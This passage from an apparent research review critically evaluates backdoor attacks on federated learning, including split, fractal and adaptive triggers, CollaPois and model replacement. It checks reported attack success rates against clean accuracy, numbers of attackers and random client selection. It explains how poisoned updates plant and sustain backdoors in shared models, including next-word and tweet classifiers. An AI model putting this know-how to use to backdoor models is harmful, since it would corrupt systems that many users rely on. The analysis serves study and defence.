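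Coverage does not guarantee a working backdoor, however, and the original evidence on SSRDBA provides little information about its performance in large federations. In the tests that Lian and colleagues reviewed, the server selected every client, so random selection could not leave an attacker out. The tests also had no period in which only honest clients trained. They compared attacks with the same trigger size but different numbers of attackers, so they cannot separate the benefit of overlap from the effect of the number of attackers.

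The test by Lian and colleagues is more informative. It kept the same four attackers and number of poisoned images, and let the server select clients at random from 100. On CIFAR-10, after 100 honest rounds, the backdoor from overlapping pairs retained 10 to 14 points more ASR than the one from single pieces. Overlap also doubled the trigger pixels in each poisoned image, which may explain part of the gain. But the total number of trigger pixels doesn't fully explain it, because overlapping pairs also beat the complete trigger placed on half as many images in every run. Across the datasets, models and times in the main experiment, overlap did better than single pieces in 19 of 24 comparisons.

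SATA, a 2025 attack by Ai and Cao, has each client learn to associate the other pieces with its own during local training. Its tests used 50 clients, five of them malicious, and selected ten clients at random in each round. Lian and colleagues report that it reached an ASR of 86.7% after 100 honest rounds. That was the best of three runs, so a typical run would have scored lower.

### Making each piece stronger

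Attackers can also keep the pieces separate but choose a pattern that loses less of its effect when divided. In *Unveiling Hidden Threats*, Wang, Shen and Lam (2025) use a fractal, a shape whose parts resemble the whole. Their trigger is based on the Koch curve, which is drawn by replacing the middle third of a line with two sides of a triangle, then doing the same to every new line segment. They hope that a network will respond to one part of the curve almost as strongly as to the whole.

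The paper's theory does not establish that fractal pieces are stronger than ordinary ones. It assumes that when an attacker divides an ordinary trigger into n pieces, each piece keeps at most 1/n^0.8 of the trigger's strength, or about 11% for the 16 pieces in the main experiment. The theorem for fractal pieces gives each one a strength proportional to 1/n, or about 6%. The fractal pieces look stronger because the later calculation of how much poisoned data the attack saves replaces the theorem's expression with a different one, which gives about 17%.

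The experiments are more favourable to the fractal attack. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, of which ten were malicious for CIFAR-10 and 15 for ImageNet, a larger and more varied set of photos. On CIFAR-10, DBA had an ASR of 78.5% with 1,795 poisoned images, while the fractal attack had 92.3% with 1,120. Two other methods, one based on changes to the network's features and the other on natural-looking styles, fell in between.

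The paper summarises this as 92.3% ASR with 62.4% of the poisoned data that DBA requires. The ratio of 1,120 to 1,795 images is 62.4%, but the two attacks did not reach the same ASR. The text also says that 90% ASR requires 1,120 images, and it reports 92.3% with 1,250. The paper's formula relating ASR to the number of images gives 90.5% at 1,120 and 92.8% at 1,250, so 1,250 is probably the right figure for the headline result, which would be about 70% of DBA's total. On ImageNet, the fractal attack reached 89.7% ASR with 8,400 images, while the paper says DBA needs 13,200.

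A test of different curves gives better support for the idea that shape matters. Wang and colleagues varied the fractal dimension, which measures how crinkled a curve is. A straight line, with a dimension of 1, produced an ASR of 76.4%, and the Koch curve, with a dimension of 1.26, produced 92.3%. But a more crinkled line can also cover more pixels, and the paper does not report matching the pixel counts, so the Koch curve may have done better partly because it was bigger. Wang and colleagues also varied the pattern during training to make it harder to detect, which lowered the ASR slightly.

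In a large federation, needing fewer attackers would matter more than needing fewer poisoned images, because poisoning fewer images does not give an update more weight or make the server more likely to select a malicious client. Wang and colleagues model ASR as the sum of the attackers' contributions, each of which is the strength of the attacker's piece times the proportion of its data that it poisons. A stronger piece could therefore make up for fewer attackers. But the model has no term for the size of the federation, and the paper reports no test with fewer attackers on the same dataset or with a period after the attack in which only honest clients participate.

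Wang and Shen returned to the problem with two other coauthors in *Fine-Grained Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (September 2026). According to Lian and colleagues, the attack combines finely divided triggers with coordinated malicious updates. If its ASR were higher than DBA's, a test would have to separate these changes to show which was responsible. Lian and colleagues list an attacker share of 10%, but they don't list the number of attackers selected per round or an honest-only period. DBA's image experiments used a 4% share, so success at 10% would not show that finer triggers need fewer attackers.

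## The 400-client test behind the claim that small triggers fail at scale

SADBA, the self-adaptive distributed backdoor attack, was designed to match FCBA with fewer malicious clients. Feng and colleagues, who presented it at AAAI 2025, justify it with three claims about large federations: small triggers have less effect, scaling them up requires control of exponentially more clients, and going back to DBA may weaken the backdoor.

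The evidence for these claims is a table of calculated client counts and one experiment with 400 clients on CIFAR-10. In that experiment, the shared model never classified more than about 42% of ordinary photos correctly, and it did little better than guessing when the most successful attacks peaked. A high attack success rate (ASR) in such a model is weak evidence that the trigger works.

### How SADBA differs from DBA and FCBA

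FCBA needs 510 clients for a nine-piece trigger, one for each combination of pieces. SADBA instead spreads the combinations over however many clients the attacker has. It does this with Latin hypercube sampling, which covers a large range of possibilities evenly with a small sample.

An attacker can skip most of the 510 combinations and still deliver the whole trigger. Each of the nine pieces appears in 255 combinations, so a client with a randomly chosen combination has a 50% chance of holding any given piece. Nine such clients would together hold all nine pieces about 98% of the time.

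Feng and colleagues also changed where the trigger goes. DBA and FCBA normally put it in the upper left corner, whereas SADBA chooses a position for each image that makes the network represent the image more like one of the target class. SADBA also poisons the images expected to contribute most to the backdoor, rather than picking them at random, as FCBA does. In SADBA, malicious clients compare their progress and adjust their local training, because random client selection can cause some to progress less than others. The training objective also includes a term meant to make malicious updates look less unusual.

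The attacker share does not reflect everything these changes require. The attacker also needs extra data resembling the honest clients' data, and the malicious clients need a way to communicate during the attack.

They also make it hard to tell why SADBA outperforms DBA. Trigger position alone made a large difference in the 2020 DBA experiments, so a better position might account for much of the gain. Feng and colleagues mention ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to measure its effect, but the published paper doesn't include their results. It also has no results for the defences they describe as ineffective against SADBA. Lian and colleagues found no comprehensive defence benchmark in it either.

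Another gap is that Feng and colleagues do not explain whether they search for the best trigger position on each test image too. If they do, some of the measured success could come from that search rather than from what the model learned during the attack.

### Counting the clients each attack needs

Feng and colleagues list the smallest share of clients an attacker must control for each attack. The table gives their percentages for three federation sizes, along with the client counts those percentages imply.

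| Attack | Pieces | Malicious clients | Share of 100 | Share of 400 | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| DBA | 4 | 4 | 4% | 1% | 0.4% |
| DBA | 9 | 9 | 9% | 2.25% | 0.9% |
| FCBA | 4 | 14 | 14% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| FCBA | 9 | 510 | 510% | 127.5% | 51% |
| SADBA | 4 or 9 | 1 | 1% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

Each percentage is a fixed number of clients divided by the size of the federation. Nine-piece FCBA needs more clients than a 400-client federation has, and it would need 51% of the clients in a federation of 1,000. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a paper on the theory of federated backdoors, lists an honest majority as a common assumption, so the 1,000-client case falls outside the usual definition of an attack.

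This doesn't make large federations harder for FCBA, because the share of clients it needs shrinks as the federation grows. With 10,000 clients, nine-piece FCBA would need 5.1% of them.

SADBA's row in the table conflicts with the rest of the paper. The row lists one client for both trigger designs, but the method description says SADBA adapts to any attacker share between DBA's and FCBA's. That would make the minimum four clients for four pieces and nine for nine. The higher minimum also fits Feng and colleagues' claim that nine-piece SADBA can reduce the required share by up to 98.2%, which is the reduction from 510 clients to nine. A reduction to one client would be 99.8%.

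A minimum of one client is also hard to reconcile with a distributed attack, because that client would have to train on all the combinations itself. If SADBA's real minimum is the same as DBA's, any advantage over DBA has to come from a higher ASR.

Feng and colleagues also claim that SADBA raises ASR by an average of 29.7% with 14.3% fewer malicious clients. They do not state how many malicious clients they used in any experiment, but they may have run SADBA with 12, which is 14.3% fewer than FCBA's 14. That would be three times as many as four-piece DBA had. They also do not explain how they calculated the 29.7%. Comparing nine-piece SADBA with its best rival at the last plotted round on each of the three datasets gives a similar average increase of 30.3 points.

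### The 400-client results

The large-scale experiment used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10 data divided unevenly among clients. The attacks were single-shot, with "bird" as the target label.

Feng and colleagues present the results as curves. The numbers below come from text embedded in the published figure, not from measuring the curves, and small differences between them may not be reliable because the embedded values don't always match the paper's prose. In the corresponding data for Fashion-MNIST, the value for FCBA after 50 rounds is 30.7%, close to the 30.83% in the prose, but the value for four-piece SADBA is 43.5%, compared with 49.08% in the prose.

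| Attack | Pieces | ASR, about round 15 | Clean accuracy, about round 15 | ASR, round 50 | Clean accuracy, round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 1 | 40.6% | 25.6% | 4.8% | 42.5% |
| DBA | 4 | 59.2% | 20.5% | 20.4% | 35.7% |
| DBA | 9 | 96.8% | 11.5% | 11.8% | 16.9% |
| FCBA | 4 | 67.7% | 13.3% | 37.1% | 18.9% |
| SADBA | 4 | 79.0% | 13.4% | 41.9% | 23.5% |
| SADBA | 9 | 97.9% | 10.7% | 80.3% | 20.2% |

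Nine-piece SADBA looks very strong on ASR alone. Around round 15, both nine-piece attacks were far ahead of the four-piece ones, and at round 50 nine-piece SADBA was the only attack above 50%. Feng and colleagues conclude that a more complex trigger improves backdoor performance in large federations.

The clean-accuracy results make that conclusion much less secure. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a model that labels every photo "bird" would have a clean accuracy of 10% and an ASR of 100%. Around round 15, both nine-piece attacks were close to this. SADBA had a clean accuracy of 10.7% and an ASR of 97.9%, and DBA had 11.5% and 96.8%. Heavy poisoning had produced the same kind of model in the 2020 MNIST experiments.

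### How much of the success must come from the trigger

Clean accuracy limits how many ordinary photos a model can already be labelling "bird" without any trigger. Suppose its clean accuracy is A. The share of non-bird photos that it mislabels is largest if it recognises every bird, and the share of non-birds it gets right is then (A − 0.1)/0.9. If it calls all the others "bird", the share of non-birds labelled "bird" is

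1 − (A − 0.1)/0.9 = (1 − A)/0.9

An ASR above this ceiling shows that the trigger changed some of the model's answers. A lower ASR is inconclusive, because the model could have reached it even if the trigger had no effect.

At round 50, nine-piece SADBA had an ASR of 80.3%, below the 88.6% ceiling given by its clean accuracy of 20.2%. None of the six attacks in the 400-client experiment exceeded its ceiling at any of the nine plotted rounds.

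This does not show that the backdoors failed. A badly damaged model that still responds to the trigger would produce the same two numbers. A tester can distinguish the two cases by measuring the share of non-bird photos without a trigger that the model labels "bird", then subtracting that share from the ASR. Feng and colleagues do not report this share. They did plot clean accuracy alongside ASR throughout, which Lian and colleagues recommend in their reporting checklist to rule out "utility collapse".

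The tests with 100 clients give better evidence that SADBA can plant a real backdoor. Feng and colleagues ran them on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a small network. The calculation is nearly the same because each dataset has ten classes of equal or almost equal size.

| Nine-piece SADBA | ASR | Clean accuracy | Ceiling without a working trigger | Minimum effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
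| MNIST, 100 clients, round 80 | 83.9% | 60.4% | 44% | 40 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, 100 clients, round 50 | 83.5% | 50.8% | 55% | 29 points |
| CIFAR-10, 400 clients, round 50 | 80.3% | 20.2% | 89% | none shown |

The three ASRs are nearly equal, but only the first two show that the trigger had an effect. Even in those two cases, the backdoored model had low clean accuracy for a long time. On Fashion-MNIST, it was still 10.1% at round 10, when the ASR was 98.3%.

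An attack can damage a model's accuracy without making it answer "bird". By round 50, nine-piece DBA had left the model with only 16.9% clean accuracy, but the backdoor had gone: the model labelled 11.8% of triggered photos as birds, about what random guessing would give. These figures also suggest that Feng and colleagues counted only the target label as a success, despite their looser definition. If any wrong answer had counted, such a poor model should have scored far above 11.8%.

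*Hammer and Anvil* requires the attacker to preserve clean accuracy, because nobody would deploy a visibly damaged model. In experiments by Lian and colleagues with 100 clients, ResNet-18 still had a clean accuracy of about 86% on CIFAR-10 at the end of an attack. Among the 400-client models, the highest clean accuracy was 42.5%, after model replacement, and that model's backdoor had almost disappeared.

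### Why the model may have been so inaccurate

Feng and colleagues do not report the round in which their attack started, so it may have begun before the model had learned its ordinary task. Liu and colleagues found that starting this early weakened FCBA. Backdoors planted early also tend to fade faster, so ASR could have fallen quickly for reasons unrelated to the size of the trigger or the federation.

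Alternatively, the scaled updates may have badly damaged a model that had already learned the task. Feng and colleagues write that in the small-scale tests, accuracy dips during the injection and then rebounds. In the 2020 experiments, a CIFAR-10 model took 90 rounds to recover from heavy poisoning, so a poor model after 50 rounds would not be surprising. Liu and colleagues also found that too large a scaling factor destabilised the model and reduced FCBA's ASR to 0%.

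The right factor depends on the number of clients, which the paper leaves unclear. The setup section gives 500 clients for the large federation, but the results section gives 400. The setup section also describes the server selecting ten of 100 clients and gives no separate rule for the larger federation. Lian and colleagues list the large-client setup as unresolved. Under the paper's averaging rule, full model replacement needs a factor of 4,000 for 400 clients and 5,000 for 500. If the attackers and the server used different counts, the malicious updates would have been too weak or too strong.

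The speed of recovery raises further doubt about how the server averaged the updates. After model replacement, clean accuracy rose from 23.7% at round 10 to 42.5% at round 50. That seems fast, because under the rule as Feng and colleagues write it, forty rounds with 400 clients would move the shared model only about a tenth of the way towards the average of the local models, even if that average stayed fixed. The experiment may have divided the summed updates by the ten selected clients, as DBA's did, rather than by all 400. In that case, going from 100 clients to 400 would not have diluted any update.

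It is also unclear when the attack ended. In the 100-client tests, ASR starts near its peak at round 0, as it would if the plot began after the last malicious update. In the 400-client test, however, the ASR of all six attacks rises between rounds 10 and 15. Malicious updates may still have been arriving, or the backdoors may have weakened and then recovered, as some CIFAR-10 backdoors did in earlier studies. If malicious updates were still arriving, the ASR at round 50 measures persistence over at most 35 to 40 honest rounds.

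If the server had picked ten of the 400 clients at random each round, the chance that nine particular clients would all have been selected within 15 rounds is about 1 in 30,000. So the plot may begin well into the attack, nine-piece DBA may have peaked before all nine clients had contributed, or the selection may not have been random.

### Separating trigger size from federation size

Feng and colleagues tested the large federation on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, and the small one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a smaller network, so they did not test any dataset at both population sizes.

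| ASR at round 50 | Pieces | 400 clients, CIFAR-10 | 100 clients, Fashion-MNIST | 100 clients, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 1 | 4.8% | 15.9% | 23.2% |
| DBA | 4 | 20.4% | 19.6% | 25.1% |
| DBA | 9 | 11.8% | 61.9% | 76.4% |
| FCBA | 4 | 37.1% | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| SADBA | 4 | 41.9% | 43.5% | 37.8% |
| SADBA | 9 | 80.3% | 83.5% | 94.1% |

The four-piece attacks did about as well with 400 clients as with 100, and FCBA did somewhat better. Nine-piece DBA weakened the most, though it should have weakened less if small triggers were the problem. Model replacement also weakened, but it had only one attacker. Because the datasets and networks differ, the table cannot show that population size has no effect, but the four-piece results show no visible sign of the loss that Feng and colleagues describe.

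The number of pieces also doesn't reliably indicate the trigger's size. Nine pieces cover 2.25 times as many pixels as four if every piece is a block of the same size, but the total stays the same if the attacker just cuts the same trigger more finely. Feng and colleagues do not report pixel counts, and they describe the one-piece trigger as a single block, which doesn't establish whether model replacement used a smaller pattern than the other attacks.

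They attribute the advantage of complex triggers to the larger share of malicious clients these triggers usually involve, which gives the backdoor more impact. Nine-piece DBA has nine clients sending malicious updates and four-piece DBA has four, so the extra malicious clients alone could make it more effective, even if the two complete triggers were identical.

Results from Liu and colleagues cannot easily fill in the missing comparison, because they differ widely from those of Feng and colleagues even when the number of clients is the same. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that FCBA had an ASR of 79.5% after 120 honest rounds with 100 clients, while Feng and colleagues found 37.1% at round 50 with 400. On MNIST, both papers used 100 clients, yet Liu and colleagues found 99.5% after 120 rounds and Feng and colleagues found 15.3% after 80. That gap of 84 points is twice the gap on CIFAR-10,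 so the CIFAR-10 gap may not be an effect of scale.

Differences in how the honest clients train could produce gaps like these. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, reviewed 15 papers and found that researchers often choose the honest clients' training settings without a clear rationale. In the experiments behind one attack, A3FL, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame reran the attack with that learning rate held constant, the average backdoor accuracy after the attack fell by about 42%, and the number of rounds it stayed above 50% fell by up to 79%. Clean accuracy fell by up to 9.7%. Feng and colleagues do not report the honest clients' learning rate for any of their tests.

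### The evidence on going back to DBA

Feng and colleagues' third claim is that returning to DBA "may decrease backdoor performance". In the 400-client test, whether it did depended on the number of trigger pieces and on the round.

| Round | DBA, four pieces | DBA, nine pieces | FCBA, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.1% | 39.9% | 50.7% |
| about 15 | 59.2% | 96.8% | 67.7% |
| 20 | 39.8% | 95.8% | 65.7% |
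| 30 | 36.9% | 85.6% | 63.9% |
| 40 | 20.7% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| about 45 | 16.8% | 37.9% | 44.7% |
| 50 | 20.4% | 11.8% | 37.1% |

With four pieces each, DBA's ASR was lower than FCBA's throughout, and 17 points lower at round 50. DBA's model had a higher clean accuracy, at 35.7% compared with 18.9% for FCBA. Nine-piece DBA had a higher ASR than FCBA from about round 15 to round 40, then quickly fell behind. The early lead is weak evidence because the model's accuracy was close to chance at the time.

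Nine-piece DBA had a higher ASR than FCBA on both small-scale datasets. On Fashion-MNIST its ASR was 61.9% at round 50, twice FCBA's 30.7%, and on MNIST it was 57.8% at round 80, against 15.3%. It also beat four-piece SADBA, which had 43.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 13.7% on MNIST. Nine-piece DBA's higher ASR came with lower clean accuracy, particularly on MNIST, where it was 55.3% at round 80, compared with 84.9% for FCBA. Four-piece DBA was close to FCBA on MNIST at every plotted round from 20 onwards, although it had been well behind in the original FCBA experiments.

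Four-piece SADBA looks similar to FCBA on ASR, as Feng and colleagues claim. It was 5 to 13 points ahead at round 50 on all three datasets, and slightly behind by round 80 on MNIST. Its clean accuracy was about 10 points lower than FCBA's at the end of the MNIST test and about 8 points lower on Fashion-MNIST. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SADBA does not adapt well to extremely uneven data, where FCBA had also struggled.

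None of these comparisons holds the number of attackers constant, so the 17 points lost by going back to four-piece DBA with 400 clients could simply result from having ten fewer attackers.

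## What happens with thousands of clients and random selection

A federation of 400 clients is far smaller than the phone networks that train keyboard software. Researchers have simulated backdoor attacks on federations of 3,400 to 660,000 clients, and many worked. In nearly all of these tests, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the clients, so a larger federation also had more malicious clients. Triggers split among clients were much less effective than complete ones when the server picked clients at random.

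### Attackers with a few percent of the clients, or less

In 2019, Sun and colleagues ran an early test on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, treating each writer as one client and using 30 clients per round. The attackers trained the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s, without adding a pattern to the images. The attack worked better when 3.3% of clients were malicious (about 110) than when 0.33% were (about 11), and the researchers concluded that success declines once the share falls below 1%.

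That threshold may not apply to pixel triggers. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers, so honest training directly corrected the backdoor. With a pixel trigger, no honest client has images containing the pattern.

Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, tested an attack called CollaPois with 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% of clients malicious. The attacker first trains one complete backdoored model, X, on the malicious clients' pooled data. Whenever the server selects a malicious client, that client sends an update pointing from the current shared model towards X. These updates reinforce one another, while honest updates point in many directions and partly cancel. No client holds a separate piece of the trigger, so the attack doesn't depend on any particular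 client.

If the server takes a plain average, the malicious updates in each round move the shared model a fraction of the remaining distance towards X. That fraction equals their share of the round's updates, and over many rounds it averages out to the malicious share of all clients. With 1% of clients malicious, the model would cover half the distance to X in about 69 rounds if the honest updates cancelled out perfectly. With 0.1%, it would take about 690. The calculation doesn't depend on the total number of clients.

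Lai and colleagues also derive a minimum number of attackers, and this too is a share of the population. Suppose the malicious updates have full strength and every honest update makes the same angle β, in radians, with the line along which the malicious ones pull. In the worst case, where the honest updates oppose the attack, the formula gives a minimum share of

(2 − β²)/(4 − β²)

This minimum share of attackers is 31% at 60 degrees and 2.5% at 80 degrees, so the more scattered the honest updates, the fewer attackers are needed. But the derivation replaces cos β with 1 − β²/2, which is a poor approximation at wide angles. With the actual cosine, the minimum share is cos β/(1 + cos β), or 33% at 60 degrees and 15% at 80. An attack can succeed with a smaller share when honest updates don't all oppose it, but the theorem gives weaker support for very small shares than the approximation suggests.

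The experiments used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, with 3,400 clients, and Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, with 5,600 clients. The server selected 1% of clients per round, or about 34 for FEMNIST and 56 for Sentiment140.

| Attacker share | Attackers, FEMNIST | Attackers, Sentiment140 | Clients counted | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 5 | most affected quarter | 74.7% |
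| 0.5% | 17 | 28 | most affected quarter | 86.1% |
| 1% | 34 | 56 | all | 79.9% to 83.3% |

(Lai and colleagues print 7 attackers for the 0.5% share on FEMNIST, but 0.5% of 3,400 is 17.)

At 1%, ASR varied with how unevenly the classes were spread among clients, from 79.9% with nearly even data to 83.3% with the most uneven data, where most clients held little besides one class. This agrees with the theory that scattered honest updates help the attacker, but the gain is small for such a large change in the data.

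### Who is affected, and how far to trust the numbers

Average ASR can hide large differences between clients, because each client in these experiments may adapt the shared model to its own data. In one breakdown on FEMNIST, ASR was 98.5% for the most affected 1% of clients, 67.1% for the next 24%, 58.2% for the next 25% and 31.6% for the remaining half. The average weighted by group size is about 47%. Lai and colleagues found that the most affected clients had a mix of classes closest to the attackers' pooled data, and they suggest that these clients' updates align better with the malicious ones.

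The results for the most affected quarter exaggerate the attack's success, because Lai and colleagues ranked clients by the sum of clean accuracy and ASR, so they selected this group partly for clients on which the attack worked. They acknowledge that ASR averaged over all clients is lower at these shares. Most of these results also come from tests with defences in place, so comparing them directly with the 1% row is unsafe. In one case, with 0.1% of clients malicious on FEMNIST, two simple defences cut ASR to 4.55% even in the most affected quarter, although clean accuracy fell by 23.8%.

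A more basic problem with the tweets is that the printed formula for ASR counts every test example a client holds, including those already in the attacker's target class. If half the tweets are in that class, a model with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 50%. If the classes are spread very unevenly across clients, about half the clients would hold almost only target-class tweets, and a clean model that classified those tweets correctly would give these clients an ASR near 100%. Unless the experiments departed from the formula, the most affected quarter of clients on Sentiment140 might include many with no working backdoor.

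This affects FEMNIST much less because it has 62 classes. CollaPois averaged 91.25% there with 1% of clients malicious, which is the paper's best evidence that 34 attackers can plant a backdoor among 3,400 clients. But it isn't evidence about small triggers. The image trigger slightly warped the whole picture, and the text trigger was a fixed term.

Lai and colleagues also compared CollaPois with DBA, model replacement and ordinary data poisoning, in which each malicious client trains on its own triggered data. CollaPois beat all three on both datasets. On Sentiment140, ordinary poisoning came closest, about 26 points behind. Lai and colleagues report that CollaPois lost 1% of its ASR over 40 rounds, compared with 40% for model replacement. But Lian and colleagues found no mention in the paper of a period with only honest clients, so these figures may not measure persistence.

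### What random selection does to a split trigger

The four attackers in DBA's repeated attack took part in every round, but random selection of ten clients from 100 would have brought them together only about once in 18,700 rounds. With four attackers among 1,000 clients, that would fall to about once in 197 million rounds. If the attacker still controlled 4% of the 1,000 clients, with ten training on each of the four trigger pieces, all four pieces would appear in the same round about once in 22,000 rounds.

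In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared complete and split triggers when the server selects clients at random. In both cases, 10% of clients were malicious and the trigger had the same total number of pixels. The DBA and FCBA papers did not compare the two with equal numbers of attackers. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without an attack.

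| | CIFAR-10, 100 clients | FEMNIST, 3,550 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Clients per round | 10 | 30 |
| Complete trigger, average ASR in the last 30 attack rounds | 58.2% | 65.2% |
| Split trigger, average ASR in the last 30 attack rounds | 37.8% | 0.2% |
| Complete trigger, honest rounds with ASR above 50% | 263 | 48 |
| Split trigger, honest rounds with ASR above 50% | 0 | 0 |

The split trigger performed worse on both datasets and had no effect on FEMNIST. Its zero for persistence on CIFAR-10 is less informative than it looks, because persistence measures how long ASR stays above 50%, and ASR peaked at 46.1% even during the attack.

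The CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 74% before the attack. If it stayed near that level, misclassification alone could account for an ASR of at most 29%. In that case, both triggers had some effect, though the split trigger may have added as little as nine percentage points.

Dao and colleagues blame the loss of joint participation. They think the trigger pieces reinforce each other when they arrive in the same round, which doesn't happen under random selection. They write that DBA improved when they restored conditions like those of 2020, but the appendix they cite covers other experiments.

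Their numbers fit the explanation badly. If the attackers are spread evenly over four pieces of the trigger, all four pieces would appear together in about 0.2% of rounds on CIFAR-10 and 7% on FEMNIST, where each round includes three times as many clients. Over 300 attack rounds, that is less than one such round on CIFAR-10 and about 22 on FEMNIST. Yet the split trigger partly worked on CIFAR-10 and completely failed on FEMNIST. The datasets and networks differ, so this doesn't rule out an effect of joint participation, but something else must have mattered more on FEMNIST.

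One possible explanation is that each piece gets less training. When 10% of clients share four pieces, each piece appears in about 2.5% of the updates, while the complete trigger appears in 10%. In the forced attack of 2020, each piece appeared in 10% of the updates. Forcing the attackers to take part therefore synchronised the pieces and also supplied four times as much of each one as random selection did in the tests by Dao and colleagues. A test of synchrony alone would have to compare the same number of malicious updates sent together and spread out.

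Sun and colleagues ran a similar test with an undivided backdoor, comparing random selection with a fixed schedule that delivered the same average number of attackers. The attack worked about as well under both, though slightly better under the fixed schedule. Irregular selection by itself therefore seems to weaken the attack only a little when every attacker carries the whole backdoor. Split triggers might be more sensitive. Lian and colleagues cite an attack on event-stream data that divides the trigger into time slices and can lose its backdoor if the server selects the attackers only early in training.

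Dao and colleagues found that the split trigger was also weaker in their single-shot test, where every attacker takes part and so no piece of the trigger is missing. This is another reason to doubt that random selection explains the whole gap.

### Population as a cause in its own right

Among these experiments, BackFed's language tests had the most clients, with 83,293 for predicting the next word in Reddit posts and 660,120 for classifying tweets. With 10% of clients malicious, model replacement kept ASR above 95% during 200 rounds of attack and the 200 honest rounds that followed. Clean accuracy on the tweets dropped by more than three points when the attack began, then recovered.

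A population of 660,120 clients doesn't protect a model when a tenth of them are malicious. The attacker controlled about 66,000 clients, so the server picked an average of five of them in each round of 50.

No published experiment appears to vary the population while keeping the attackers the same. In *Lurking in the shadows* (2024), an attack on personalised models kept its ASR above 80% without defences as the federation grew from 50 to 200 clients, but the malicious share stayed at 10%, so the number of attackers grew from five to 20. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) comes closer, with one attacker in every round and populations from 2,400 to 51,548. However, the larger population came from a different dataset, and an attacker who is present in every round avoids the main disadvantage of a large federation, which is that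 random selection rarely picks any given client.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 and then 5,000 clients, with the same share of attackers, and saw no clear change in the damage. Their attacks aimed to lower the model's overall accuracy, not to plant a backdoor, and the average client had only 10 images in the larger population, down from 50.

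Results differ on whether selecting more clients per round weakens an attack. In *BDPFL* (2025), a paper on a defence, DBA's success fell as the server raised the share of clients selected per round from 10% to 80%. *BDPFL* attributes this to each attacker having less weight in the average. That explanation holds only if the number of attackers per round stays the same or grows more slowly than the number of clients selected. Under random selection the two grow in proportion, so Shejwalkar and colleagues expected no effect and mostly found none. The exception was an extreme attack on a server with no defences, where a single malicious update could ruin the model. Larger rounds helped that attack by making it more likely that at least one malicious update was included.

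If the number of clients grows but rounds stay the same size, an attacker with a fixed number of clients is selected less often. In *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025), one malicious client among 1,000 was active about 15 times in 1,000 rounds. With ten times as many clients, it would be active once or twice. No one has measured how much this weakens a backdoor, or whether it weakens small triggers more than large ones.

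### What these shares mean in devices

*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes a system for training Google's keyboard models with 6,500 devices per round. A phone can join only when it is charging, idle and on an unmetered connection, and after taking part it must wait, for example three days, before it can join again. For strong privacy guarantees, the gap between a device's turns is typically hundreds to thousands of rounds. At 6,500 devices per round, a gap of 1,000 rounds requires a population of at least 6.5 million devices.

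That is a lower bound for training one model, and the number of installed copies is much higher. Shejwalkar and colleagues put Google's keyboard at about a billion installations in 2021.

| Attacker share | Of 5,600 clients | Of 6.5 million devices | Of 1 billion installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | fewer than 1 | 650 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | about 6 | 6,500 | 1 million |
| 1% | 56 | 65,000 | 10 million |
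| 10% | 560 | 650,000 | 100 million |

Five or six malicious clients are few in a simulation, but the same 0.1% share of a billion installations is a million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that an attacker who only alters the data on devices might reach 0.1% of a production federation. They suggest a limit of 0.01% for an attacker who breaks into devices and controls their updates, as CollaPois and model replacement require. They estimate that an attacker would pay about $25 per phone, so buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, before any tampering. These limits rest on expert judgement about cost rather than a count of compromised devices.

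By that standard, even the smallest share in the CollaPois experiments is ten times too high, and the 10% in BackFed is 100 times the limit for altered data. Lai and colleagues call 0.01% to 10% a practical range, citing Shejwalkar and colleagues, who propose much stricter limits.

Even if only 0.01% of devices were malicious, a server that selected 6,500 devices at random would pick at least one attacker in nearly half of all rounds. But each attacker would contribute only one of the 6,500 updates, and Google's system limits the size of each update, so scaling it up could not fully make up for its low weight. Bagdasaryan and colleagues succeeded with eight attackers among 80,000 clients, but their attack depended on scaling, and each round had only 100 clients.

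Random selection offers no protection in federations of banks or hospitals. These have at most about 100 members, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, and the server selects all of them in every round. An attacker who controlled four members would therefore have all four pieces of a split trigger in each round, as in the 2020 experiments. The difficulty is gaining control of four members, and Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a lasting takeover unlikely because the members are bound by contract and run professionally maintained software.

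## Whether larger models weaken small triggers

Feng and colleagues make their claim about federations with many clients, but "large-scale" could also refer to models with many parameters. Their experiments can't show whether model size matters, because they never tested two model sizes on the same task. A few other studies varied model size, and most found larger models at least as easy to backdoor as smaller ones. But hardly any of these studies combined a small pixel trigger with federated training.

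Adding parameters does not dilute a malicious update the way adding clients can. The server averages each parameter separately, so an update gets the same weight in a network with ten million parameters as in one with ten thousand. If larger models do resist small triggers, the cause must be how they learn or something else that changes with their size.

### What else changes with size

Larger models often take larger images. The four bars that Xie and colleagues used on MNIST cover 16 pixels, or 2% of the image. On a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks, 16 pixels cover only 0.03%, and the attacker would need 1,024 to cover 2%. If the attacker kept the original 16, the backdoor might be weaker on the larger network even if the number of parameters made no difference.

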